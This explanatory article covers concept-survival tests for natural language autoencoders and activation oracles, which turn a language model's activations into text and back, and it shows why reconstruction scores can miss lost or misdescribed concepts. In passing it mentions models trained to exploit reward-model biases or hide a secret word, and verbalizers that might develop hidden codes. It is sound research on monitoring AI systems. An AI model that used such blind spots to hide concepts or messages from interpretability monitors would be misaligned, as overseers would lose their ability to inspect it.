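# Concept-survival tests for text explanations of model activations

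## How an activation is turned into words and back

A concept-survival test checks a written explanation of a language model's internal state. Some interpretability methods describe one such state in words, then have a second model rebuild it from the words alone. The tester picks a concept, such as "this text is in French", and tests whether the original state contains it, the description states it, and the rebuilt state contains it. The concept survives if all three are true.

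"Concept-survival test" is a description, not an established term. Researchers who measure much the same thing call it information recovery, claim grounding or probe accuracy. Most of the evidence concerns natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which a team at the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Much of this evidence comes from preprints only months old.

### Activations, layers and directions

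A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer adds something to the list at every position, drawing on the positions before it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation, written $h$, is the list at one token position after one layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, each activation has 2,048 numbers. The model has 28 layers, so a paragraph of a hundred tokens produces 2,800 activations. The target model is the model whose activations someone wants to explain.

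A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space can represent a concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example of a model with three neurons, whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] over many texts about cats. The arrow from zero to that point is a direction, and a new activation that extends far in that direction probably has something to do with cats.

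*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis as the claim that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. If so, the features have to overlap, and each neuron takes part in many of them. The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is therefore a working assumption, to be tested for each concept.

### The round trip

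Explanations of activations are hard to check because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes training another model to reconstruct the activation from the explanation, and counting the explanation as good if that model succeeds. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two halves, the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target model, which stays frozen (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

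The verbalizer is a full copy of the model with a fixed prompt, which asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector and contains a placeholder token where the vector should go. The researchers replace that token's embedding with $h$ multiplied by a large constant, so the activation enters the bottom of the network where a word's embedding normally would. For open models, scaling the vector to about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer it was taken from works reasonably well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect, though they haven't studied it carefully, that a long vector passes through the early layers mostly intact and so reaches the depth where the network can use it.

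The verbalizer then generates the explanation, $z$, by sampling one token at a time, as any language model does, up to roughly 500 tokens. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same activation will usually give different explanations. The verbalizer receives only $h$ from the target, not the prompt or the reply.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target with every layer above $l$ removed, where $l$ is the layer $h$ came from. It receives $z$ inside a second fixed prompt, which presents $z$ as a text to be summarised and ends where the summary would begin. The researchers take the activation at the last token of that prompt and apply a learned affine map, multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector, to get the reconstructed activation, $\hat h$. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is there because the copy's activation and $h$ lie in different regions of the same space. The copy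 has just read a description, whereas the target was partway through the original text when it produced $h$.

In one of the paper's examples, the first line of a rhyming couplet ends "had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 has written any of the second line, the explanation describes a jokey verse that probably ends on "rabbit", and the second line does end on that word. The explanation also quotes a phrase about a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. NLA explanations often contain inventions like this.

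### How the two halves learn

Plain copies of the target can't do this job. The target was never trained with a mid-network activation in place of a word, so an untrained verbalizer given one produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut snippets of text at random points, record $h$ at the last token of each, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary $s$ of the text up to that point. Then they fine-tune the verbalizer to produce $s$ from $h$ and the reconstructor to produce $h$ from $s$.

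For each summary, Claude is prompted to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, concentrating on what such a model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text is cut off. For a passage on a Korean court purge of 1519 that stops partway through the word "Joseon", the summary mentions the formal chronicle style and the need to finish the name. The authors concede that this method introduces unknown biases into the explanations. The warm start teaches the verbalizer Claude's guess at what a model would represent, which may differ from what $h$ contains.

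The main phase trains both halves together on one quantity, the average squared distance between the original and the reconstructed activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{verbalizer}(h)}\left[\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The explanation is the input, $h$ is the target, and each step adjusts the weights to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$. The verbalizer affects the loss only through the text it samples, so the researchers train it with reinforcement learning, using the negative squared error as the reward. In the open-model versions, for example, the verbalizer produces a group of candidate explanations for the same activation, the reconstructor scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring candidates more likely. Within each step, the reconstructor that scores the explanations is treated as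 fixed.

The loss does not reward readable English or true statements. Gibberish that let the reconstructor recover $h$ would score just as well, and in early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. The warm start helps keep the text readable, as does a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's word-by-word probabilities move away from their values at the end of the warm start. The authors found little sign of hidden codes in their trained NLAs, but they think enough further training would probably produce them.

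### Scoring the reconstruction

The standard score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. A system that ignored its input and always returned the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got 0.3 to 0.4 from the warm start alone and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training, with FVE growing roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of steps. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the climb from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips. The team also released an NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, with an FVE of 0.752 on its own training data, as kitft reports in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*.

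These NLAs scale every activation to length 1 before measuring error, which gives the squared distance a simple meaning. If $\hat h$ has length 1 as well, then

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat h \rVert^2 - 2\,h \cdot \hat h = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

with $\theta$ the angle between the two. The loss then measures only whether $\hat h$ points the same way as $h$.

This lets one convert FVE into an average cosine, given the variance in the denominator. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, a third-party replication on a Gemma 4 model, reports a variance of 0.6269. Its FVE was 33.3% after the warm start and about 51–55% after reinforcement learning, which correspond to average cosines of roughly 0.79 and 0.85. These cosines are high partly because activations from one layer cluster in one part of the space. With the same variance, a system that always guessed the average direction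 would already have a cosine of about 0.61. FVE is therefore the less misleading of the two figures, but it scores the whole vector at once, so it can be high even when a single concept has been lost.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Detecting a particular concept in $h$ or $\hat h$ requires a separate tool, called a concept reader. The simplest is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the first group and negative for the second. The vector $w$ is the probe's estimate of the concept's direction. Because $\hat h$ is in the same space as $h$, the researcher can run the same probe on both. A probe takes little compute and, as a single linear operation, has little capacity to add information that isn't in the activation. But it needs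 labelled examples, detects only the concept they label, and can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need the concept in advance. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of just a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i(h) = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $f_i(h)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation and penalises using many features at once. As Šekrst and Geld point out, it doesn't reward meaning, so a person or a model names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and writing down what they share. An SAE can also lack the concept one is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this with a version of Claude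 Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Their SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, which was one of the biases, but none for the concept of reward-model bias.

### Activation oracles

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) groups NLAs with activation oracles as activation verbalisers. The two are easy to confuse because both are language models that take in an activation and output English, but only an oracle answers a question.

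Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build the oracle's prompt from a layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They add each activation $v$ to the oracle's own state $h_i$ at the placeholder, just after the second layer, at matched length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The training set has about a million examples whose answers are known from the source text: questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no classification questions, and prompts to predict the tokens just before or after the activation. The trained oracles generalized to harder cases. On a model trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

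An oracle has no reconstructor, so nothing in its training checks an answer against the whole activation. The question itself can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public Qwen3 oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong, that they hallucinate when pushed for specifics, and that many apparent successes come from paraphrasing nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training data meant to fix these problems, and its abstract reports modest but significant improvements.

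Chalnev independently built Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, a method much like the NLA. Despite having "Activation Oracles" in its name, it has a reconstructor.

### Descriptions of single neurons and features

The oldest of these text explanations describe single neurons. A neuron here is one unit in a layer's feed-forward block that outputs a single number, and its description is meant to cover what it does across all texts. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the approach to work that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. They showed GPT-4 the text samples that activated each neuron of GPT-2 XL most strongly and had it write a description. A second model, the simulator, then used the description to predict the neuron's activation at every token of some text. The description's score is the correlation between the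 predicted and real activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

Simulation scoring set the pattern for the field, which later applied it to SAE features too. Detection scoring, from 2024, is a simpler variant in which the judge model only has to decide whether a given text would make the unit fire. Both methods pass a description if it predicts firing, so a description of something merely correlated with what the neuron actually does can pass until the data change. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show another kind of failure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The machine-written description of what makes one neuron fire doesn't mention the name "John", even though the neuron pushes the model towards that token in two unrelated settings. One is a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and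 the other is a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

Scores have risen a great deal since 2023. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire, November 2026) used AI agents to run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this test easier, because a description can be less precise and still distinguish a passage about Colorado from an arbitrary web page than from a passage about Utah. The paper's simulation test is harder. It switches a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and puts simulated values in its place. For the neuron's strong firings, this undid 73% of the repairable damage.

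Goodfire's wider claim, which is disputed, is that neurons were readable all along and that superposition was the wrong diagnosis. Cammarata argued this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work "not a significant update to the big picture", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports, and objected that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. A survival test can go ahead either way, since a probe can find a usable direction whether one neuron or several hundred carry the concept.

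A concept-survival test needs an explanation that can be turned back into a whole activation, and of the methods here only the NLA design provides one. Goodfire's simulation comes closest among the others. It turns words into a number and puts that number back into the running model, but it restores only one neuron at a time. With an activation oracle, one can check whether a concept is in $h$ and whether the answer states it, but the method has no step that turns the answer back into an activation. Someone could train a reconstructor on the oracle's answers, but a "yes" to a question about sentiment would provide almost no information about the rest of the vector.

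## What it means for a concept to survive, and why the overall score does not show it

Suppose a doctor asks the target model about a drug dose without mentioning their job. The model may infer the job from their writing, and one of its activations may then contain the concept "the user is a doctor". An NLA can turn that activation into text and back with an FVE of 0.75 and still lose that concept.

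### Presence, statement and recovery

Presence means that a concept reader, such as a linear probe fitted to activations from doctors and non-doctors, finds the concept in $h$. Statement means that $z$ contains the concept in some wording. "A physician writing about a patient" counts and "a question about medicine" doesn't, and a person or a judge model has to decide the cases in between. Recovery means that the same concept reader finds the concept in $\hat h$. Over many activations, these give two rates:

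$$\text{recovery rate} = P(\text{recovered} \mid \text{present})$$

$$\text{survival rate} = P(\text{stated and recovered} \mid \text{present})$$

The probabilities are taken over explanations as well as activations, because the verbalizer samples its text. The same activation can produce one paragraph that mentions the doctor and another that doesn't.

The two rates can be far apart. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a probe finds the doctor in 200 activations and the verbalizer writes one explanation of each.

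| | Recovered in $\hat h$ | Not recovered in $\hat h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in $z$ | 90 | 20 |
| Not stated in $z$ | 50 | 40 |

The recovery rate is 140 out of 200, or 70%, and the survival rate is 90 out of 200, or 45%. The difference comes from the 50 explanations that led the reconstructor to a doctor without mentioning one. Some of these may imply a doctor through ordinary context, such as a ward round and a prescribing decision, which a language model can interpret as any reader would. Others may rely on a private code, meaning false wording that the reconstructor learned to interpret during joint training. The stricter survival rate matters because someone reading the explanations to learn what the model has inferred about the user won't find a doctor mentioned in any of the 50. The tester has to count the pairs directly to get this rate. Multiplying the recovery rate by the statement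 rate of 55% would give 38.5%, which is too low because explanations that state the concept in this example are also more likely to lead to its recovery.

Both rates count only activations that contain the concept, because an explanation can't preserve something that was never in $h$. This condition also excludes cases where the verbalizer adds the concept itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbalizer could in principle make inferences beyond what the activation encodes. If $h$ contains only "ward round" and "dosage", the verbalizer might write that the user is a doctor, and the reconstructor would then encode that in $\hat h$. A tester who checked only the text and the reconstruction would count this as a success. The recovery rate also needs a baseline, because a probe that answers "doctor" for nearly every reconstruction will give a high rate whatever the explanations contain.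 The tester therefore also needs the rate for activations without the concept.

*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) gives a real case in which activations contain information that the texts don't state. Its system has the same round trip as an NLA, with texts of up to 128 tokens. It received activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, taken at the space after sums such as "4 * 7 =". The texts mostly offered 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was. But on problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe at the same position got the first digit of the answer right every time, which suggests the model had worked out at least part of the answer by the middle of the network.

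The preprint *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses probes for the same purpose. Fine-tuning gave each target model a hidden word, such as "moon" or "leaf". Linear probes could reliably predict the word from a model's activations, even when the model's reply had nothing to do with the word. So if an oracle fails to name the word, the reason can't be that the word is absent from the activations.

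### The best case for the overall score

FVE still gives some indication of how informative the explanations are. Nobody has a complete list of what an activation encodes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose five settings in which they could anticipate some of that information. A grader then checked whether the explanations contained it. They repeated this at several points in the training of NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and performance on all five evaluations improved as FVE rose.

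Some gains were small. On the classification evaluation, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. The authors suggest that the missing information may not be in the chosen activation, that the evaluation may be noisy, or that the information may be hard to put into words even for a perfect verbalizer. A test of presence could separate the first explanation from the other two. The authors also note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five, so the evaluations are mainly useful for comparing NLAs with each other.

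In their September 2026 preprint *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues provide stronger support for the score. They retrained NLAs for three open models and tested them on pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model answers a question like "Who lent the book?" twice, once using only the explanation of the right text and once using only the explanation of the other text. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities it gives the correct answer in the two cases. An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book scores zero.

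At the end of the warm start, the judge typically gave the correct answer about two to three times as much probability with the right explanation as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred updates of reconstruction training, this ratio had grown to between three and eleven. The reward did not involve Alice or Bob, so training on reconstruction alone had made the texts more specific to their activations.

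Most of that growth came from the wrong explanation misleading the judge more. The benefit of the right explanation over none was smaller. The judge started from chance, 50%, on each two-way question. The right explanation raised its typical probability for the correct answer to about 60–67% after the warm start and 68–82% late in training (converted from the log scores that Lek and colleagues report). The gains levelled off after about 200 of the 1,600 updates.

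So if FVE rises during a training run, the explanations are probably becoming more informative on the whole. The relationship is weaker between models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout, but it still did best on four of the five evaluations. The authors caution that differences between the target models make this hard to interpret.

It is weaker still for a single concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the Haiku 3.5 variant trained to exploit reward-model biases, and counted how often explanations mentioned terms related to those biases at successive points in the NLA's training. Mentions generally increased, but they spiked about halfway through and then fell back. The authors can't explain the spike, but they suggest that it may be noise in the string matching, or that an NLA's recall of any one concept may not improve steadily with training.

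### A lost concept can leave the score almost unchanged

FVE is a weighted average, and a single concept usually has a small weight. Squared distances add up over perpendicular directions, so one can split the score into a part along the concept's direction and a part for everything else. Let $q$ be the share of the variance that lies along the concept's direction, $\rho_c$ the fraction of that share the reconstruction explains, and $\rho_{\text{rest}}$ the fraction it explains of the remainder. Ignoring the small correction from rescaling vectors to length 1,

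$$\text{FVE} = q\,\rho_c + (1-q)\,\rho_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose a concept accounts for 1% of the variance, so $q = 0.01$. If a reconstruction returns only the average value along the concept's direction but is perfect everywhere else, then $\rho_c = 0$, $\rho_{\text{rest}} = 1$ and FVE is 0.99, which is close to perfect even though the concept is lost. Conversely, a reconstruction that recovers this concept exactly and nothing else has an FVE of 0.01.

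One can also calculate how high FVE would have to be to guarantee anything about the concept. The error along one direction can't exceed the total error, so $q(1-\rho_c) \le 1 - \text{FVE}$, which rearranges to

$$\rho_c \ge 1 - \frac{1 - \text{FVE}}{q}$$

At an FVE of 0.75, the right-hand side is above zero only for a concept that accounts for more than a quarter of the variance. For a concept that accounts for 1%, FVE must exceed 0.99 to rule out a total loss. The NLAs that Anthropic evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they left 20–40% of the variance unexplained, enough to hide the loss of many concepts of that size.

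The loss of a rare concept is even harder to notice. If a concept occurs in a fraction $p$ of activations and shifts each of them by a distance $\delta$ along its direction, the shift contributes $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the variance. Suppose that one activation in a thousand comes from a conversation with a doctor, and that this concept shifts an activation of length 1 by 0.3. The shift then contributes about 0.00009, which is 0.014% of the total variance in a layer where that total is 0.63, like the Gemma 4 layer in the previous section. An NLA that always lost the concept would have an FVE about 0.00014 lower than one that never did, which is far too small a difference to notice between two training runs.

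Training still penalizes the verbalizer for leaving out the doctor. The reward applies to each activation separately, and on a doctor's activation the omission adds about $\delta^2 = 0.09$ to the squared error. That is large compared with the average squared error, which would be about 0.16 at an FVE of 0.75. The verbalizer may well learn to mention the concept, but FVE can't show whether it did, because it averages the one activation in a thousand that involves a doctor with the 999 others.

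### Some information earns no reward at all

A small share of the variance still earns a small reward. Lek and colleagues show that some information can earn none, even with the best possible reconstructor. Many different activations could lead to the same explanation, and the reconstructor has to return a single vector for all of them. Write $\mu(z)$ for the average of the activations compatible with explanation $z$. Because $h$ and $\hat h$ both have length 1, the expected loss given $z$ is

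$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\mu(z)\cdot \hat h$$

The reconstructor minimises this by pointing $\hat h$ in the same direction as $\mu(z)$, which gives

$$\min_{\lVert \hat h \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

The best achievable loss depends only on the length of the average of the compatible activations. This length is close to 1 when the activations nearly all point the same way, and 0 when they cancel out. If extra wording rules out half of these activations but leaves their average unchanged, it doesn't improve the best achievable loss.

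Their example has four equally likely activations in a plane, pointing right $(1,0)$, left $(-1,0)$, up $(0,1)$ and down $(0,-1)$. With no explanation, the four average to $(0,0)$ and the best possible loss is 2. The explanation "horizontal" is true and useful, since it rules out up and down. But left and right also average to $(0,0)$, so the loss is still 2.

The explanation "right or up" also cuts four candidates to two, but their average is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, with length 0.71, and the loss falls to about 0.59. Both explanations carry the same amount of information, but only "right or up" lowers the loss. With "horizontal", every possible $\hat h$ has the same average loss, including one that points straight up. The reconstruction may therefore be vertical even though the text correctly describes the original activation as horizontal, so recovery fails.

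It is unclear how often this happens in a real model. The result assumes an optimal reconstructor and a fixed verbalizer, and a total loss of reward requires the averages to match exactly. Activations from one layer tend to cluster in one part of the space, so they are unlikely to cancel as completely as left and right do.

Concepts like "the user is a doctor" are probably mostly safe from this problem. If a linear probe cleanly separates activations with the concept from those without it, the two groups lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, so their averages must differ. Stating the concept will then normally move $\mu(z)$ and improve the score, unless the rest of the text already made the concept clear. "Horizontal" is different because no straight line separates left and right from up and down. The blind spot is therefore most serious for concepts that the model stores nonlinearly.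 A survival test that uses a linear probe as its concept reader would probably miss those too, so a tester who suspects one needs a nonlinear reader. Lek and colleagues respond with a training variant, Flow-NLA, that rewards text for narrowing the whole range of possible activations, not just for moving their average.

### Finding the right activation with the wrong description

Retrieval seems like a stricter test than FVE because the text has to distinguish one particular activation from the others. Chalnev generated descriptions of 1,000 activations, turned each description back into a vector, and looked for the nearest original activation. The nearest one was correct 95.7% of the time, and the correct one was among the nearest five 99.1% of the time. Chalnev thinks this mostly confirms that the cycle works, "not that the descriptions are good".

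That caution makes sense because retrieval needs so little information. Ten independent yes-or-no facts are enough to pick one item out of 1,000, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A description can provide those facts through the topic, genre, grammar and last word, while omitting everything else or getting it wrong. In one of Chalnev's examples, the text is about Alice giving apples to Bob, and the description has Sarah giving away marbles. The description correctly includes a female character handing over a number of objects, which would help a lot in finding the activation in a mixed pool, but it would fail a test for the concept "apples".

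Chalnev also had GPT-5 read the descriptions and answer yes-or-no questions about the original texts. GPT-5 did little better than chance (50.7–54.8%) on questions about which language a text was in, because the descriptions were missing that information. Chalnev suspected that the English-only training data was the cause and trained a second version with multilingual text, which raised accuracy to 78.5–85.5%. Chalnev advises anyone who knows in advance what they want to ask about an activation to train a probe instead of reading the description.

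An initialization study that Lek and colleagues cite separates reconstruction from truth almost completely. The researchers used Anthropic's released code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. They gave one the normal warm start. For the other's warm start, they told Claude to write statements that were related to each text but false. After the warm start, the NLA with the false statements had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal one. By the end of reinforcement learning it had almost caught up, at 0.68 against 0.70.

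Its explanations had hardly become truer. The researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts and had a judge model split the explanations into claims and check each one against the text. For the NLA with the false start, 99.3% of the claims were implausible, which in this study means false about the text. The ordinary NLA did better, but only 7.6% of its claims were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% after the warm start.

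There are two likely explanations. Both would give an FVE of about 0.7, but they would give different results on a survival test. The first is that a few true details account for most of the FVE. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it was told to make everything up, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. If so, most other concepts in the activation may be missing from $\hat h$, and their recovery rates would be low. The second is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way, and the reconstructor learned the pattern. A concept could then have a high recovery rate and a survival rate near zero.

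Another result from the same study is more favourable to reconstruction training. In a separate run, every warm-start summary ended with the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, and reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. Because the sentence never varied, it took up space without carrying any information about the activation. Reconstruction training seems to be good at removing words that don't help the reconstructor, but a false statement that does help can stay. These results come from one small model and 20,000 documents, and the pattern may be different in a larger model.

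### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain in general terms why this can happen. They distinguish between identifying an activation, which means giving enough information to pick it out, and characterising it, which means correctly describing what it does in the model. Reconstruction tests only whether an explanation identifies the activation.

Šekrst and Geld's main example is an explanation that lists some words which activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then makes a claim about the state's function, that it is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor can use the listed words to roughly locate the vector. In the limiting case they consider, the claim adds nothing to the reconstruction, so deleting it would not affect the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class,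 would change the score only to the extent that the new words happened to move the vector.

They make the same point with a finding about Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a "Texas" feature on its way to the answer "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first gives any idea of how the model got from the question to the answer. The two phrases would still get the same score if the reconstructor recovered only what they have in common.

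One objection is that edited explanations can change what a model does. In the rhyming example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, changed related words too, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. When this difference was scaled up enough, the model stopped ending its couplet on "rabbit" and most often ended it on "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

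In a second experiment, a system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no numbers, so the steering wasn't just making a particular word more likely.

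Šekrst and Geld accept these results but argue that they support less than they seem to. Editing the word moves the reconstruction to a different region of the activation space, and the model responds. This shows that the state is causally connected to the choice of number. But the state could still be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain kind of output, since all of these would respond to the same steering in the same direction. They also point out that the evidence came from the steering, which tested what the model actually did. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a word that picked out the same region but misdescribed it.

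Their reply seems right about reconstruction, but their main example is idealised. A real reconstructor uses the whole explanation, so a clause about softening bad news might well move $\hat h$ towards something that matters in $h$. The argument shows that a good score doesn't guarantee a correct description, but how often descriptions are wrong is an empirical question.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft from October 2026, offers early evidence on this. It uses the reconstructor of a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA to compare explanations, preferring the one whose reconstructed vector is closer to the original. The activation's own explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points. So this NLA identifies its activations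 extremely well, but its reconstructor barely distinguishes a true explanation from a slightly false one. The experiment covers only claims that the conversation can confirm or refute, and does not test claims about what a state does in the model, which are the ones that worry Šekrst and Geld most.

### What a test of one concept adds

One way to see what a survival test can contribute is to consider three claims that an explanation might make:

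1. The user is a doctor.
2. The model represents the user as a doctor.
3. The model is giving exact doses because it represents the user as a doctor.

The first is about the world, and one can check it against the conversation or by asking the user. A survival test gives evidence about the second. If the probe is sound, passing the test shows that $h$ contains the concept, that the explanation states it and that the reconstruction preserves it. FVE can't establish any of this, because it doesn't measure the doctor concept separately.

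The concept reader is also more independent of the verbalizer than the reconstructor is. Šekrst and Geld argue that a proper check on an explanation must be one that the verbalizer's training could never have adapted to. The reconstructor fails that condition because it was trained together with the verbalizer. A probe fitted separately on labelled activations comes much closer to meeting it. If an explanation describes a nurse instead of a doctor, most of the reconstruction might be unaffected because the two occupations have so much in common, but a probe that separates doctors from nurses could still show that the concept was lost.

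A survival test cannot settle the third claim, which is about the concept's role. A probe detects information that is available in the activation, whether or not the model uses it. In the Dallas example, a probe for Texas would detect the concept in the original activation. Suppose two phrases for Texas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", both lead to a reconstruction that contains the concept. Texas then survives with either phrase, so the test cannot show which one explains the answer. To establish the role, researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

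Šekrst and Geld propose a similar test for explanations, in which one edits a clause about the state's role and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause, which should be labelled unverified. If it does, one can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the target model's activation and check whether the model behaves as the clause predicts. They would also print the identifying and characterising parts of an explanation in separate fields, so readers can see which part the score supports.

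A survival test comes before that steering step, because steering with a reconstructed "doctor" direction is of little use if the original activation never contained the doctor, or if $\hat h$ has lost it. Even when the concept survives, steering can fail for other reasons. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the "mouse" explanation, Opus 4.6 continued as before. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where they had an NLA for the layer at which earlier work had located the model's planning. In Opus, the plan may have most of its effect at a different layer from the one the NLA reads, which is a reason they suggest for the partial success of their steering on that model.

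## Choosing a concept and showing that the activation contains it

To test whether "the user is a doctor" survives, researchers first need texts in which the user is a doctor, texts in which the user isn't, and a rule for borderline cases such as medical students. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that detect and steer concepts, defines a concept detector as any function that takes an activation and returns a yes or a no. Researchers then score the detector against texts with known labels. In practice, the concept is whatever separates the two sets of texts, so if every doctor in the positive set writes about dosages and nobody in the negative set does, researchers end up testing for dosages.

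Pairs of texts that differ only in the concept help to prevent this. Here is a made-up pair:

- "I'm covering the ward tonight and the patient in bed four is in pain. What's the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen?"
- "I'm visiting the ward tonight and the patient in bed four, my dad, is in pain. What's the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen?"

Both end with the same question, so any difference between the activations at the question mark must come from the earlier words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same idea to find a direction for "I am being tested", comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched control prompt. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applied it to 1,036 concepts, pairing stories about each concept with stories about its opposite. A tester needs many pairs with varied clues, because a detector trained only on the pair above might just learn to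 tell "covering" from "visiting".

The tester also has to choose the concept's level of detail. It can be a theme ("the conversation is about medicine"), a named entity ("the user works at St Thomas' Hospital") or an exact fact ("the user asked about 400 mg"). Each level needs its own negatives. A football conversation is a fair negative for the theme, but the exact fact needs conversations where the user asked about 200 mg or 600 mg. It's best to choose the level before reading any explanations, because it is tempting to settle for "medicine" after seeing that they don't mention a doctor.

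### Where the right answer comes from

The easiest labels to get are facts about the input text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (preprint, November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing used the age group of bloggers, the era of books written between 1700 and 1920, and the native language of people writing essays in English. They asked Qwen3-8B to report each attribute, giving it either the text or NLA explanations of four to eight activations from random points in the text. The model was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. This suggests that the activations contain information about writers that the model doesn't report when asked directly.

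A correct label for a text, such as its author's age, doesn't show that the activation contains that information. Scores for the bloggers' ages stopped improving after the first 100 steps of NLA training, and changes to the training method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations, which come from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, contain little information about age.

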